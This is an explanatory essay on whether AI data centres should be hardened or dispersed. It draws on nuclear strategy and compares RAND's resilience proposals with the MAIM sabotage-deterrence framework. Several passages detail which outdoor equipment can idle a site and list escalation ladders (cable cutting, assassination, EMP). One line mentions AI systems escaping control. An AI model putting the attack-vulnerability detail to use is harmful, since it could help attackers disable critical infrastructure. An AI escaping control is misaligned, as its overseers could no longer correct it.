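# Hardened and Dispersed AI Data Centres: Military Doctrine and Strategic Stability

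## Data centres, physical protection and strategic stability

AI data centres house the specialised chips that train or run artificial intelligence models. Their owners can harden them, by strengthening them against attack, or disperse them across many places, so that an enemy cannot easily stop the work. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Just over a week later, *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) urged governments to spread such sites out geographically and treat them as critical infrastructure. Whether that is wise depends partly on engineering and partly on how rivals behave when one of them becomes harder to hurt. Most of the vocabulary for describing that behaviour comes from nuclear strategy.

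### What an AI data centre contains

The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform very large numbers of calculations at once, and they sit close together in cabinets called racks. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, describes a standard NVIDIA rack that holds 72 GPUs, stands a little over two metres tall and covers about half a square metre of floor. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, enough for 100 American homes. A rack in a data centre that does no AI work commonly draws about 10 kilowatts.

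The chips need a fast network because they share one job. Training a model means comparing its predictions with the right answers and adjusting it, trillions of times over, with the work divided among all the chips. Microsoft's *Inside the world’s most powerful AI datacenter* describes the company's Fairwater site in Wisconsin as one supercomputer of hundreds of thousands of GPUs. The site's designers stacked the racks on two storeys because longer distances between them would slow the exchange of results. Storage systems five football fields long supply the data. The chips sit idle at times if the network or the storage falls behind, and stop working if either fails.

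Data centres usually draw electricity from the grid through a substation, sometimes from gas turbines on or near the site, and often from both. Diesel generators provide backup power during interruptions; the plans for one site in Project Rainier, a group of data centres for the AI company Anthropic, include 238 of them. They are a short-term remedy. In the United States, according to Epoch AI's guide, a gigawatt-scale set could reach the pollution threshold for major permitting requirements within a few hours of running. Batteries are also important because the load is unsteady. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, an April 2026 report from the International Energy Agency, describes repeated swings of more than half a site's rated server load within a second.

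All that power becomes heat, which air alone removes too slowly. Liquid flowing through metal plates on the chips carries the heat to a water loop, and equipment outside the building releases it into the air. Fairwater uses 172 twenty-foot fans for this last step. Without cooling, the chips overheat and the operator has to shut them down.

Finally, fibre-optic cables connect the site to its users and to other data centres. If these cables were cut, a training run that fits inside one site could in principle continue for a while, but a site that answers users' queries would immediately become useless to them.

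A data centre can keep running when part of a system is damaged. Losing one fan in 172, for example, only slightly reduces cooling. But it needs every system to operate, and Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) concludes that disabling cooling, transformers or generators can take a large computing cluster offline. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the capital cost at about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing hardware, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networking. An attacker can therefore idle this expensive hardware by destroying cheaper equipment outdoors. Repairs might still be slow, since the IEA reports that supplies of energy equipment for data centres are tightening.

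### Training, inference and ordinary cloud sites

An ordinary cloud data centre runs many small, independent jobs, such as websites, email and business software, mostly on general-purpose processors. According to the IEA's overview page *Artificial intelligence*, a traditional data centre usually needs 10 to 25 megawatts, while a large AI centre can need more than 100.

Training sites build models. According to the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, by Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, training can occupy more than 100,000 GPUs, which need about 150 megawatts. (The article prints 150,000 megawatts by mistake. At 72 chips to a rack, 100,000 chips fill about 1,400 racks, which draw about 140 megawatts at 100 kilowatts each.) Inference sites run the finished model for its users, and Vogt and Kollars estimate that each needs about half as much power as a training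 site. Across all sites, however, inference appears to account for a growing share of AI computing, though Brookings notes that analysts disagree about how far the balance has shifted.

Brookings and Epoch AI also disagree about where inference has to happen. Brookings treats it as sensitive to delay and therefore better placed near users. Epoch AI calculates that distance hardly matters for a language model, because a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model may take ten seconds to write a long answer. Distance matters more for self-driving cars and some video games. Epoch AI's calculation looks decisive for most current uses, which would give a government or company a wide choice of places if it wanted to move inference away from danger.

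In practice the categories overlap. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes Fairwater as well suited to training but built for a mixture of work, including fine-tuning existing models and generating synthetic training data. Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, serves Anthropic, the software firm Cursor, and SpaceXAI, which owns the chips. An attack meant to halt one company's training run there would also hit the others.

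The biggest sites have outgrown the older figures. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) compares them by IT power, which is the electrical capacity for computing hardware alone. Cooling and other overheads typically add 20 to 40 per cent. In September 2026 Colossus 2 was the largest operating site, at about 946 megawatts. By November a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon and Anthropic share, had overtaken it at about 1,037 megawatts. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was third at about 824 megawatts, slightly more than the city of San Diego uses on average. These estimates come largely from satellite images and permits, and about one in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the order of the top two is far from certain. Fairwater in Wisconsin should pass them all in 2028, at about 2,263 megawatts.

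Power is only a rough guide to computing capacity, since chips differ. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts that site's capacity at the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, an older NVIDIA chip that analysts use as a unit, and its capital cost at $35.8 billion. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that a data centre run by the Chinese company Huawei at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of that capacity.

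### Means of protection

Hardening makes a site better able to withstand a strike. Builders can put the data halls underground, thicken walls and roofs, or shield the transformers and chillers. How much hardening is enough depends on the weapon, since a wall that stops fragments from a small drone may not withstand a heavy bomb. Cooling also limits hardening, because the heat must reach the open air somewhere.

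Dispersal is meant to prevent a single strike from being decisive. Each building remains as vulnerable as before, but the attacker has more of them to hit. Dispersal works only if the surviving sites can take over the lost work, which is easier with many small jobs than with one very large training run. Microsoft already links its AI data centres over long distances so that several can train a model together, and counts resilience among the benefits.

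An owner may try to prevent targeting by hiding a data centre's location, or only its use. At the largest scale, location is harder to hide than use, because rows of chillers show up in satellite images. Even after finding a site, Epoch AI sometimes cannot tell which company is renting the computing inside.

All of these are passive defences, which limit what an attack can achieve. Active defences target the attacker's weapons, using interceptor missiles or jamming that cuts a drone off from its operator or navigation signals. They can protect a site that was not designed for war, but interceptors can run out.

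Spare capacity is another passive measure, meant to shorten the interruption when a site is damaged. Examples include a second transformer, surplus chillers, or idle chips in another region. Some sites already have spare capacity for commercial reasons. The IEA calculates that, to be reliable, a data centre relying on its own gas-fired power needs 30 to 70 per cent more generating equipment than its demand alone would suggest, although one raid could destroy all the turbines if they stand side by side. However, Epoch AI increasingly finds that the largest AI sites have much less backup power than their peak load.

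Brookings says that reinforced buildings, underground halls, jamming and air defence are all available but costly, and that they may not protect against sustained swarms of cheap drones or attacks on the surrounding power supply. These measures also address only physical attacks and do not stop malicious code in the cooling controls.

### Stability, strikes and deterrence

Strategists recommended this kind of protection for computers long before large AI models existed. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, a Cold War memorandum, argued that the "vehicles, data processing, and communications" of American defences should be "hardened and dispersed". The stated purpose was to fight a nuclear war and limit the damage to the United States, which would not necessarily have reassured an adversary.

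Such an adversary might fear losing what is usually called strategic stability. The term has no agreed definition, and *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) sets out usages that range from a narrow military condition to general harmony among states. In the narrow sense, rivals have little incentive either to strike first in a crisis (crisis stability) or to build up arms against each other (arms-race stability).

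In the economist Thomas Schelling's classic account of how a crisis becomes unstable, each side could destroy the other's weapons by striking first, so each has reason to fear that the other will, and that fear gives it a reason to strike. In October 1969, during a border conflict with the Soviet Union, the Chinese defence minister Lin Biao put China's nuclear forces on alert because he thought a Soviet nuclear attack was imminent. The same fear causes arms-race instability, but more slowly. Worry that Soviet forces might not survive an American attack appears to have helped persuade Nikita Khrushchev to authorise a major build-up of long-range weapons in 1962. Acton observes that such a build-up can create a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less safe.

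Acton regards the two as one phenomenon on different timescales, in which a state feels vulnerable and changes its forces. Measures to protect computing would also vary in speed, since excavating a hall takes years while switching on jammers might take minutes. In August 1978, the United States dispersed aircraft from several bomber bases after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the East Coast. Such moves can make forces safer but also send an escalatory signal that the government may not intend, and quick measures to protect computing have the same drawback.

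In nuclear strategy, a first strike aims to destroy the enemy's weapons before the enemy can use them. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after such an attack. Missile submarines are the standard example because they are hard to find at sea. In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter argued that deterrence depends on weapons surviving a first strike. He objected that a commentator who expected ten American hydrogen bombs to deter even a Soviet Union with ten thousand warheads had assumed that the ten bombs would reach their targets. The Atlantic Council explains that if both sides can be confident of retaliating, neither can expect to gain by striking first.

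A pre-emptive strike forestalls an attack that a state believes is imminent. Soviet war plans in the 1960s, for example, relied entirely on striking before an American attack. A preventive strike forestalls a danger expected later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981. Bombing a data centre to stop a rival's AI programme would normally be preventive. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, depends on threats of preventive action. Schelling's theory deals mainly with pre-emption, so its lessons do not automatically apply to such threats.

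Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a set of lecture notes, follows the political scientist Glenn Snyder in dividing deterrence into two forms. Deterrence by punishment threatens unacceptable harm after an attack, such as using submarines to destroy the attacker's cities. Deterrence by denial persuades the attacker that the attack will not succeed without unacceptable losses. Putting missiles in hardened shelters has this effect, among others, and burying a data centre is denial in the same sense. A surviving data centre can go on computing, but it cannot be fired at the attacker as a surviving missile can, so any retaliation would have to come from other forces.

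Critics have long complained that the concept of strategic stability treats war as a by-product of hardware. Acton concedes that the main causes of conflict are political and that the hardness of silos is only one influence on a decision to pre-empt. The concept describes an added pressure on leaders who are already close to war, and he thinks that pressure is worth removing. No one should expect the design of a data centre to do much more than that.

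Cold War practice offers one precedent for protecting data centres and one against. In a 1990 joint statement, quoted in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Contemplating Strategic Stability*, Washington and Moscow undertook to make their nuclear systems more survivable. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* traces the 1972 treaty restricting missile defences to the idea that stability rests on mutual vulnerability. Under this approach, weapons were to be protected while countries remained vulnerable to attack. A data centre that runs a state's economy and also builds its most powerful military technology does not fit clearly into either category.

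Analysts disagree over whether protecting data centres reduces or increases tension between rival states. Some argue that protection removes the incentive to attack them. Others argue that states are less likely to seek dominance while their data centres are exposed, so a state that fortifies its own will appear to its rivals to be preparing to do so.

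## The case that protected data centres make attack less likely

The researchers who make this case, most of them at RAND, argue that a government that expects to lose the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, may fear what the winner will do to it. It may then be tempted to attack the leader's computing before the race is over. But an attack has downsides, so it makes sense only if it has a reasonable chance of stopping the programme. If the computing would survive, the temptation should disappear.

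### Fear of losing the race

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, lists four things that enthusiasts expect AGI to give the state that owns it: military and cyber power that others cannot resist, defences that would stop even a large nuclear attack, explosive economic growth, and the means to manipulate a rival's political system. In his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that leaders act on such expectations whether or not they are realistic, and that a leader who expects a rival to become invincible may prefer to fight now. His example is Japan in 1941, which launched a disastrous war because the status quo looked worse.

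There is some evidence that officials would feel the temptation. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article, describes six exercises that RAND ran in 2025, in which analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials played the US president's national security cabinet. They learned that China had an AI system that could find and repair software flaws, and that the United States was losing its long-standing access to Chinese networks. Many players wanted to sabotage the system or exploit the remaining access while they could, and several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it". The players had very little reliable intelligence about what the system could do.

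Players in the exercises risked nothing, and American players are a poor guide to how Beijing would act. Part of what alarmed the players was a rival closing its own weak points, and building protected data centres might alarm rivals in a similar way.

Physical attack is already openly discussed. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* reports on "Superpowers and AGI", a paper by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. Stokes considers what the United States could do if China reached AGI first, from sabotage and cyberattack to missiles and bombs, which he describes as the last and most dangerous resort.

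The fear may be weaker in China. Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then put the technology to better use themselves. In that case they would want to steal American research, and bombing its source would be counterproductive. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Michael Mazarr, another RAND researcher, similarly reports in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that most accounts of official Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition, in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model. If Chinese leaders do think this way, protecting data centres would be a precaution in case they changed their minds.

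### The Cold War model

The idea that survivable forces keep the peace comes largely from Albert Wohlstetter's 1958 essay for RAND. He compared two superpowers with vulnerable forces to duellists in a Western, where whoever waits is unlikely to survive. Protected forces would remove that pressure to shoot first. Both sides could also safely take precautions against accidental war, such as sending bombers up with orders to turn back unless they receive further instructions.

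Even with shelter and dispersal, a country might have almost nothing left to retaliate with. In the example of the ten hydrogen bombs, Wohlstetter supposed that the bombers stood at ten separate points, in shelters that could withstand anything outside the bomb crater. He estimated that a bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving a huge missile attack.

Survival was also only one of six requirements for a retaliatory force. The force had to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there, and destroy its targets despite any shelters. Meeting one requirement often made another harder to meet. Submarines, for example, received their orders through long-distance signals that an enemy could jam.

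The difficulty with dispersal was cost. A squadron of heavy bombers, with its tankers and other equipment, cost about half a billion dollars over five years, while a missile that might destroy it on the ground cost about $16 million. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the defender would spend at least ten times as much as the attacker. Wohlstetter concluded that some dispersal was essential but had to be combined with shelter, warning and other measures. A large AI data centre faces the same problem, because it concentrates far more money in one place than a bomber squadron did.

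### Denial, punishment and reassurance

Mueller applies this tradition to AI by sorting the ways of averting a preventive attack into denial, punishment and reassurance. Suppose a government believes that an attack has a probability *p* of stopping its rival's programme, that stopping it would be worth *V* compared with letting it continue, and that attacking would bring losses of *C*, including those from any retaliation. The attack looks worthwhile when *pV* is greater than *C*. Denial lowers *p*, punishment raises *C*, and reassurance lowers *V* by making the rival's AI look more tolerable.

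Most of what an owner can do to protect a data centre counts as denial. Mueller includes active defences, concealment and deception, hardening, and resilience, by which he means redundancy (some of it perhaps in allied countries), the capacity to rebuild, and a design with no single point of failure. Hardening differs by target, since a wall that protects a data centre from a missile does not protect software from a hacker or an engineer from an assassin. Mueller also counts pre-emptive attacks on the enemy's weapons as denial, though between the United States and China these could start the war both sides were trying to avoid.

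Passive measures have the advantage of working whether or not the rival believes a threat or a promise, because the protection is already in place when the rival decides whether to attack. But they require the owner to spend money and accept slower progress, mostly in advance. Owners who think that reaching AGI first is enormously valuable will be especially reluctant to accept delay, and their rivals have the most to fear.

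Partial protection may achieve little, because an attacker can target whatever remains exposed. Denial also works badly when attacks are cheap. If stopping the programme is worth 100 to the attacker and the attack costs 20, the defender must get the chance of success below one in five, or below one in a hundred if the attack costs only 1. Mueller notes that some ways of attacking AI would need very little investment.

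Threatening punishment might help fill this gap, and it can be cheaper, since the United States already pays for forces that could fight China. The threatened retaliation has to go beyond the attacker's AI sector, because a state that is losing the race might willingly sacrifice that sector to destroy the leader's. Nuclear weapons make a large missile attack on American or Chinese AI very risky, because even a small chance of nuclear war is frightening, but few people would believe a threat to answer a single act of sabotage with nuclear weapons. Governments can make smaller threats more credible by drawing red lines, which also show an opponent how far it can safely go, or by placing likely targets near civilians so that an attack looks more likely to escalate.

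The victim also has to know whom to punish. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on seven games, played between June 2025 and April 2026, in which China exploited American anger about AI before physically attacking AI infrastructure. The players struggled to identify the attacker in time for the answer to be useful. Mueller points out that an attack small enough to hide may also do limited damage. Even so, covert sabotage is the hardest case for both denial and punishment. It is cheap, so denial has to make success very unlikely, and it is difficult to trace, so threats of punishment deter less.

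Reassurance could include technology exchanges between American and Chinese firms, openness about a government's plans for AI, or even deliberately leaving AI infrastructure open to attack. This last measure contradicts denial, and Mueller accepts that no state can maximise both denial and reassurance. He doubts that deliberate vulnerability would be easy to arrange in the United States, where the sector is large, partly redundant and privately owned. It would also reassure a rival only if the rival believed it could do enough damage to restrain the owner.

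On balance, he favours protection. Most measures that protect an AI programme add little offensive military power, so they should not make a rival less secure as new bombers would. This is a fair account of thick walls and spare transformers, but it overlooks the offensive uses that the protected computers might have.

### AGI Rideout and Resilient Equilibrium

Mueller later developed the argument into a strategy with David Frelinger, a RAND policy researcher who began his career as a nuclear analyst. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI sector more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces. They aim to avoid a strategic disaster on the way to AGI and to leave future leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

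The term "rideout" comes from nuclear planning, where it meant being resilient enough not to have to respond to an attack immediately. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast about the paper, Mueller explains that he and Frelinger have a longer period in mind. In the 1950s both superpowers feared a disarming surprise attack. By the late 1960s their arsenals were much more survivable, crises were less intense and leaders had more choices. Mueller and Frelinger want to get through the arrival of advanced AI in the same way. They compare it to shooting the rapids, because a government has only limited influence over the speed of the current and cannot see far ahead. Frelinger sees time as the main benefit of resilience, because leaders who can survive a mistake do not have to treat every decision as their last.

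*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an assessment from an anonymous blog, lists the measures second-hand. They include hardening, redundancy and dispersal of infrastructure, protection for personnel, AI-enabled defensive systems, and the development of countermeasures to new threats. A new National Intelligence Center for AI would watch for dangerous military applications, and a new Strategic AI Response Agency would help produce countermeasures quickly. The Pentagon's existing Strategic Capabilities Office would have a coordinating role.

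The blog's author disputes the paper's claim that this strategy is relatively low-cost. Duplicate sites and new agencies are expensive, and engineers who work on resilience are not working on better models. The objection is reasonable, although the cost would depend heavily on how much protection the government wanted. The author also sees a tension in the plan for an intelligence centre. Frelinger and Mueller doubt that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet they expect analysts to spot dangerous uses of AI early enough to counter them. These tasks differ, since a weapon may leave more traces than a training run, but spotting dangerous uses in time could still be very hard.

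Mazarr's proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, puts more weight on diplomacy. It concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, cooperate against shared dangers such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and show restraint in using new AI capabilities. The United States would also gather better intelligence on foreign AI programmes and keep investing so that it did not fall decisively behind.

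Mazarr's central recommendation is resilience. He proposes hiding and dispersing parts of the AI system, defending them against physical and virtual attack, hardening targets and adding redundancy, so that nobody could launch a successful pre-emptive strike on it. He would also make the rest of society more resilient through much stronger cybersecurity, protection for critical infrastructure and preparations for operating when systems fail. Much of the danger he foresees comes from criminals, terrorists and AI systems that escape control, so these measures would be useful even if no state ever considered bombing a data centre.

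This is close to the opposite of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the system of sabotage threats that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed. Mazarr thinks their proposal is impractical and reverses Cold War logic. Peace between the superpowers depended on neither being able to strike first without suffering retaliation, and he wants to recreate that condition by combining protected AI with the ability to retaliate by many means.

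He concedes that there is too little trust between the two countries for promises alone to be enough. A mutual pledge would also favour the leader of the race, which gives up very little, while the state that is behind gives up a way of stopping the leader. That state would probably sign only if it had already decided it could tolerate losing.

### Where the nuclear analogy breaks down

A data centre that survives goes on training the models its rival fears, whereas a missile that survives in its silo does not leave the enemy worse off a year later. In the algebra above, protection lowers *p* but does not reduce *V*, which may grow as the owner gets closer to AGI. The more seriously a rival takes the race, the closer to perfect the protection must therefore be. If *V* rises from 100 to 1,000 while what the attacker stands to lose stays at 20, the defender has to push the chance of success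 below 2 per cent instead of 20.

Wohlstetter recognised a version of this problem. He saw deterrence as a matter of comparative risks, and thought Soviet leaders might reasonably choose a surprise attack if the alternative was defeat in a smaller war, revolt in Eastern Europe or an American strike. Survivable American forces made a Soviet attack more dangerous without making it safer to wait. Survivable Soviet missiles did make waiting safer, because they gave Soviet leaders less reason to fear an American strike. Protecting both sides' AI programmes would not make waiting safer for the slower side in the same way, because it would still be losing.

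The analogy does hold in one respect, because protection can reassure the owner even when it does not reassure the rival. A government with exposed data centres has reason to rush to finish its programme before someone destroys it. Mazarr makes the related point that a state could escape the threat of sabotage by reaching superintelligence first. A government with protected data centres has more time to investigate a suspicious failure or wait for better intelligence, as Frelinger hopes, though it might not use that time well.

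The best replies to the problem of the surviving data centre are therefore attempts to show that a rival can tolerate losing. The Rideout strategy's countermeasures are one example. A state that can counter the weapons its rival's AI produces has less need to destroy that AI. However, this helps the United States tolerate Chinese progress and does little to help China tolerate American progress unless China builds its own countermeasures. The strategy would be more stabilising if both sides adopted it.

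The political scientist James Fearon gives a stronger reply in another chapter of Kreps and colleagues. He argues that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers. A state could protect its nuclear forces from an AI-equipped enemy with decoys, random movements and control systems with no outside connection. Even a perfect missile shield would leave other ways to deliver a bomb, such as smuggling it into the country or releasing an underwater drone near a port. An attacker also could not test a disarming strike before staking its survival on one. The loser of the AI race could therefore still deter invasion and resist coercion over anything it considered vital.

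On this view, nuclear weapons already provide a survivable deterrent, so data centres do not have to. Fearon's argument seems sound for invasion and nuclear blackmail. It is weaker when the stakes are smaller, since he accepts that better targeting could help a state seize territory, as in the opening stages of a Chinese attack on Taiwan. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, also concludes that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence.

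Mazarr answers that AI will not deliver a sudden victory. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, arriving in some fields long before others. Subjects such as biology may be too complex for greater intelligence to produce proportionate gains. Where it does help, scientists will still have to validate discoveries and factories will have to make products, which could take years. Neither side would then gain absolute superiority at any single moment, so no such moment would justify a desperate attack.

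The blog objects that nuclear weapons are static while AGI might improve itself. If it did so at machine speed, waiting out the transition would only delay a state's irrelevance. IAPS thinks a jump in capabilities is possible, perhaps from a breakthrough in algorithms, but would be surprising given the fairly steady progress so far. It says a transition lasting months or years would probably give China time to notice and respond. This only partly supports Mazarr, because China's response could as easily be an attack as an effort to catch up.

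Gradualism also weakens the case for protection that it is meant to support. A rival that can keep up with slow advances has little reason to attack even an exposed data centre, while one that faces subjugation because advances come too fast may try a strike with a very small chance of success. Protection is most likely to deter an attack between these extremes, when a government is worried enough to consider one but poor odds would still dissuade it.

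Mazarr and Mueller both acknowledge that where a government falls on that range depends on its perceptions. Mueller therefore advises the country leading the race not to exaggerate AGI's military potential when its rival is already nervous. He doubts that Washington could do much to influence how people talk about AGI, because AI companies have good reason to promise as much as possible to attract investors.

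## The case that exposed data centres restrain rivals

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, starts from the same fear as the RAND researchers but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about data centres. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a government trying to build superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that this expectation can discourage it from trying. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and it works only if saboteurs can reach the computers.

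The idea of threatening data centres predates Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI, whose members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". David Abecassis quotes the line at the start of MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), his critique of the newer proposal. Yudkowsky wanted force to back an agreement, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think deterrence can begin before anyone has signed one.

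### Why a state would sabotage its rival

They argue that one country's superintelligence would endanger the others whether or not it stayed under control. If the country lost control of it, even allies would be at risk, and if the country kept control, it might gain weapons that nobody could resist. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) mention missile defences, drones and cyberweapons, but they worry more about how quickly a country with superhuman AI scientists could keep producing breakthroughs. They also point out that promises would not help much, since an American assurance that the technology was for peaceful use would not reassure Russia.

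They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own and each generation designs the next. This could turn a lead of a few months into one that no rival could close.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, IAPS researchers Wildeford and Delaney doubt that such a large gap would open. They put China about six months behind the United States, think it could probably steal a model it could not build, and expect nuclear forces to remain a deterrent. A reader defending MAIM in the comments under their article replied that theft is a form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap. That is a fair point, but it also means that a worried government may be able to protect itself without damaging anything.

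Other analysts think the proposal exaggerates what AI can do for a state. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because its owner would still have to find uses that worked and were worth the cost. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025), Lonergan treats MAIM as an example of technologists' hype.

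But deterrence depends on what governments believe, and they may believe exaggerated claims about AI. In a later review for IAPS, Delaney estimates a roughly 70 per cent chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. One of his reservations is that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

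### From spying to bombing

The threatened sabotage follows an escalation ladder that starts with espionage, since a government must first find out what its rival is doing. Next come covert operations that spoil a training run, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Abecassis argues that escalating gradually gives the target a chance to back down, and that the attacker, who cannot know in advance which methods will work, may find that a mild one is enough.

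Delaney's version of the ladder has more rungs, including hiring criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, assassinating researchers, and exploding a nuclear weapon high in the atmosphere so that the electromagnetic pulse ruins electronics across the continental United States. He thinks China would be far less likely to use the methods near the top.

Hendrycks and Khoja consider the lower rungs credible because AI projects are exposed. The leading developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily, and according to *Superintelligence Strategy*, burying them would add years to construction. Security at most laboratories is lax. The supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block deliveries for months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but only with time and money it would otherwise spend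 on getting ahead.

Exposed data centres may also give a frightened government an alternative to war. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. This is a serious challenge to the case for protection. Thick walls and good cybersecurity make a limited attack less likely to succeed, but a government that believes its survival is at stake may respond with a larger one. Protecting a data centre from hackers therefore does not necessarily make the people inside it safer from missiles. Nobody knows how Russian leaders would choose, and they might do nothing at all.

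### Keeping data centres within reach

If exposed data centres restrain governments, governments have to keep them exposed to preserve that restraint. Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. This allows ordinary precautions, such as fences and spare transformers, although governments would have to decide which precautions count as ordinary. The commenter who defended MAIM thought that a state could, alone, enforce part of an understanding to keep data centres exposed, by threatening to sabotage any attempt to build a large one underground. States would have to agree on other parts, such as disclosing how much computing power each has, where it is and what it is doing. They might even agree to keep their computing power concentrated rather than dispersed.

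Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want large data centres in remote places, so that an attack on one would not kill people in a city. Delaney adds that a government that favours MAIM should keep such sites apart from critical military and civilian infrastructure. Fewer deaths would make escalation less likely, but would also make an attack easier to contemplate. That is why Mueller's list of ways to strengthen deterrence includes the opposite measure, placing likely targets near civilians. Remote sites therefore help make the threat of sabotage believable, but may not suit someone who wants to prevent sabotage.

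Even a large, remote site may serve several companies at once, so sabotage could harm companies other than the target. Wildeford and Delaney mention more specialised AI development infrastructure as one way to support a MAIM regime. A saboteur could then stop a dangerous project with less harm to everyone else, but operators could no longer move chips freely between training and inference as demand changed.

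Inspection would help governments tell a dangerous project from a harmless one. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage gives countries a reason to accept inspection, because rivals will remain suspicious of a country that refuses to show what it is doing. Its suggested methods include verifying the location of chips and using AI to help inspect data centres. Delaney goes further, arguing that a supporter of MAIM should not want the highest level of cybersecurity, because good security hides projects from rival governments and leaves them with fewer options short of bombing.

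This last suggestion conflicts with another aim of *Superintelligence Strategy*, keeping dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists, because a laboratory that Chinese intelligence can enter is probably easier for other thieves to enter too. Formal inspections would avoid much of this danger, since the owner would choose whom to admit, but they would require far more trust than the United States and China now have.

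### Two readings of the Cold War

The precedent for limiting protection is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted their defences against long-range missiles. Each could defend two areas, with up to 100 interceptors in each area, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one area. Both sides also agreed not to use concealment to obstruct the satellites and other technical means used to check compliance. With so few interceptors, neither government could start a nuclear war and expect its cities to survive retaliation.

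In this analogy, a fortified superintelligence project is like a missile shield. The project's owner might hope to seek dominance without suffering the consequences, so rivals would want to stop construction or build more weapons. An agreement to leave data centres exposed would remove that hope.

Mazarr interprets the same history differently, arguing that peace rested on each side's secure ability to retaliate. He accepts that both superpowers explored weapons and doctrines for striking first, but he thinks their leaders understood that a large nuclear attack would be futile. In his view, MAIM would make attack, or the constant threat of it, the normal way of keeping order.

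The treaty gives each reading some support, since it left cities largely undefended but did not stop either side from hardening its missile silos. A deeper problem with the analogy is that neither superpower wanted to destroy the other's cities as an end in itself. The cities were useful as hostages only while they survived. A state that fears a rival's AI, however, gains by destroying an exposed data centre, because the AI is inside. In that respect the data centre resembles an unsheltered bomber, and Wohlstetter wanted to protect bombers because they were attractive targets for a first strike.

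Hendrycks and Khoja call the nuclear parallel pedagogical and do not rest their case on it. They say MAIM relies on states disrupting a project when they see it as an imminent threat, not on retaliation after an attack. They compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. That is a closer match, but the United States and China, unlike Iran, both have nuclear weapons they could use in response.

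### Whether anyone would carry out the threat

RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) replied to the proposal within the month in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, questioning whether sabotage could support a stable balance. Mazarr later restated their case, arguing that the basic threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

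Hendrycks and Khoja would dispute how much a saboteur has to hit. They think the leading projects depend on a few enormous sites with careless security and delicate supply chains, so an attacker has many ways to cause a serious failure without destroying a whole industry. The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. A single well-placed fault could be enough to interrupt one training run, but preventing a country from ever resuming the work would require something much closer to the campaign that the RAND researchers describe. A state practising MAIM can begin with the easier task, but a determined rival could force it towards the harder one.

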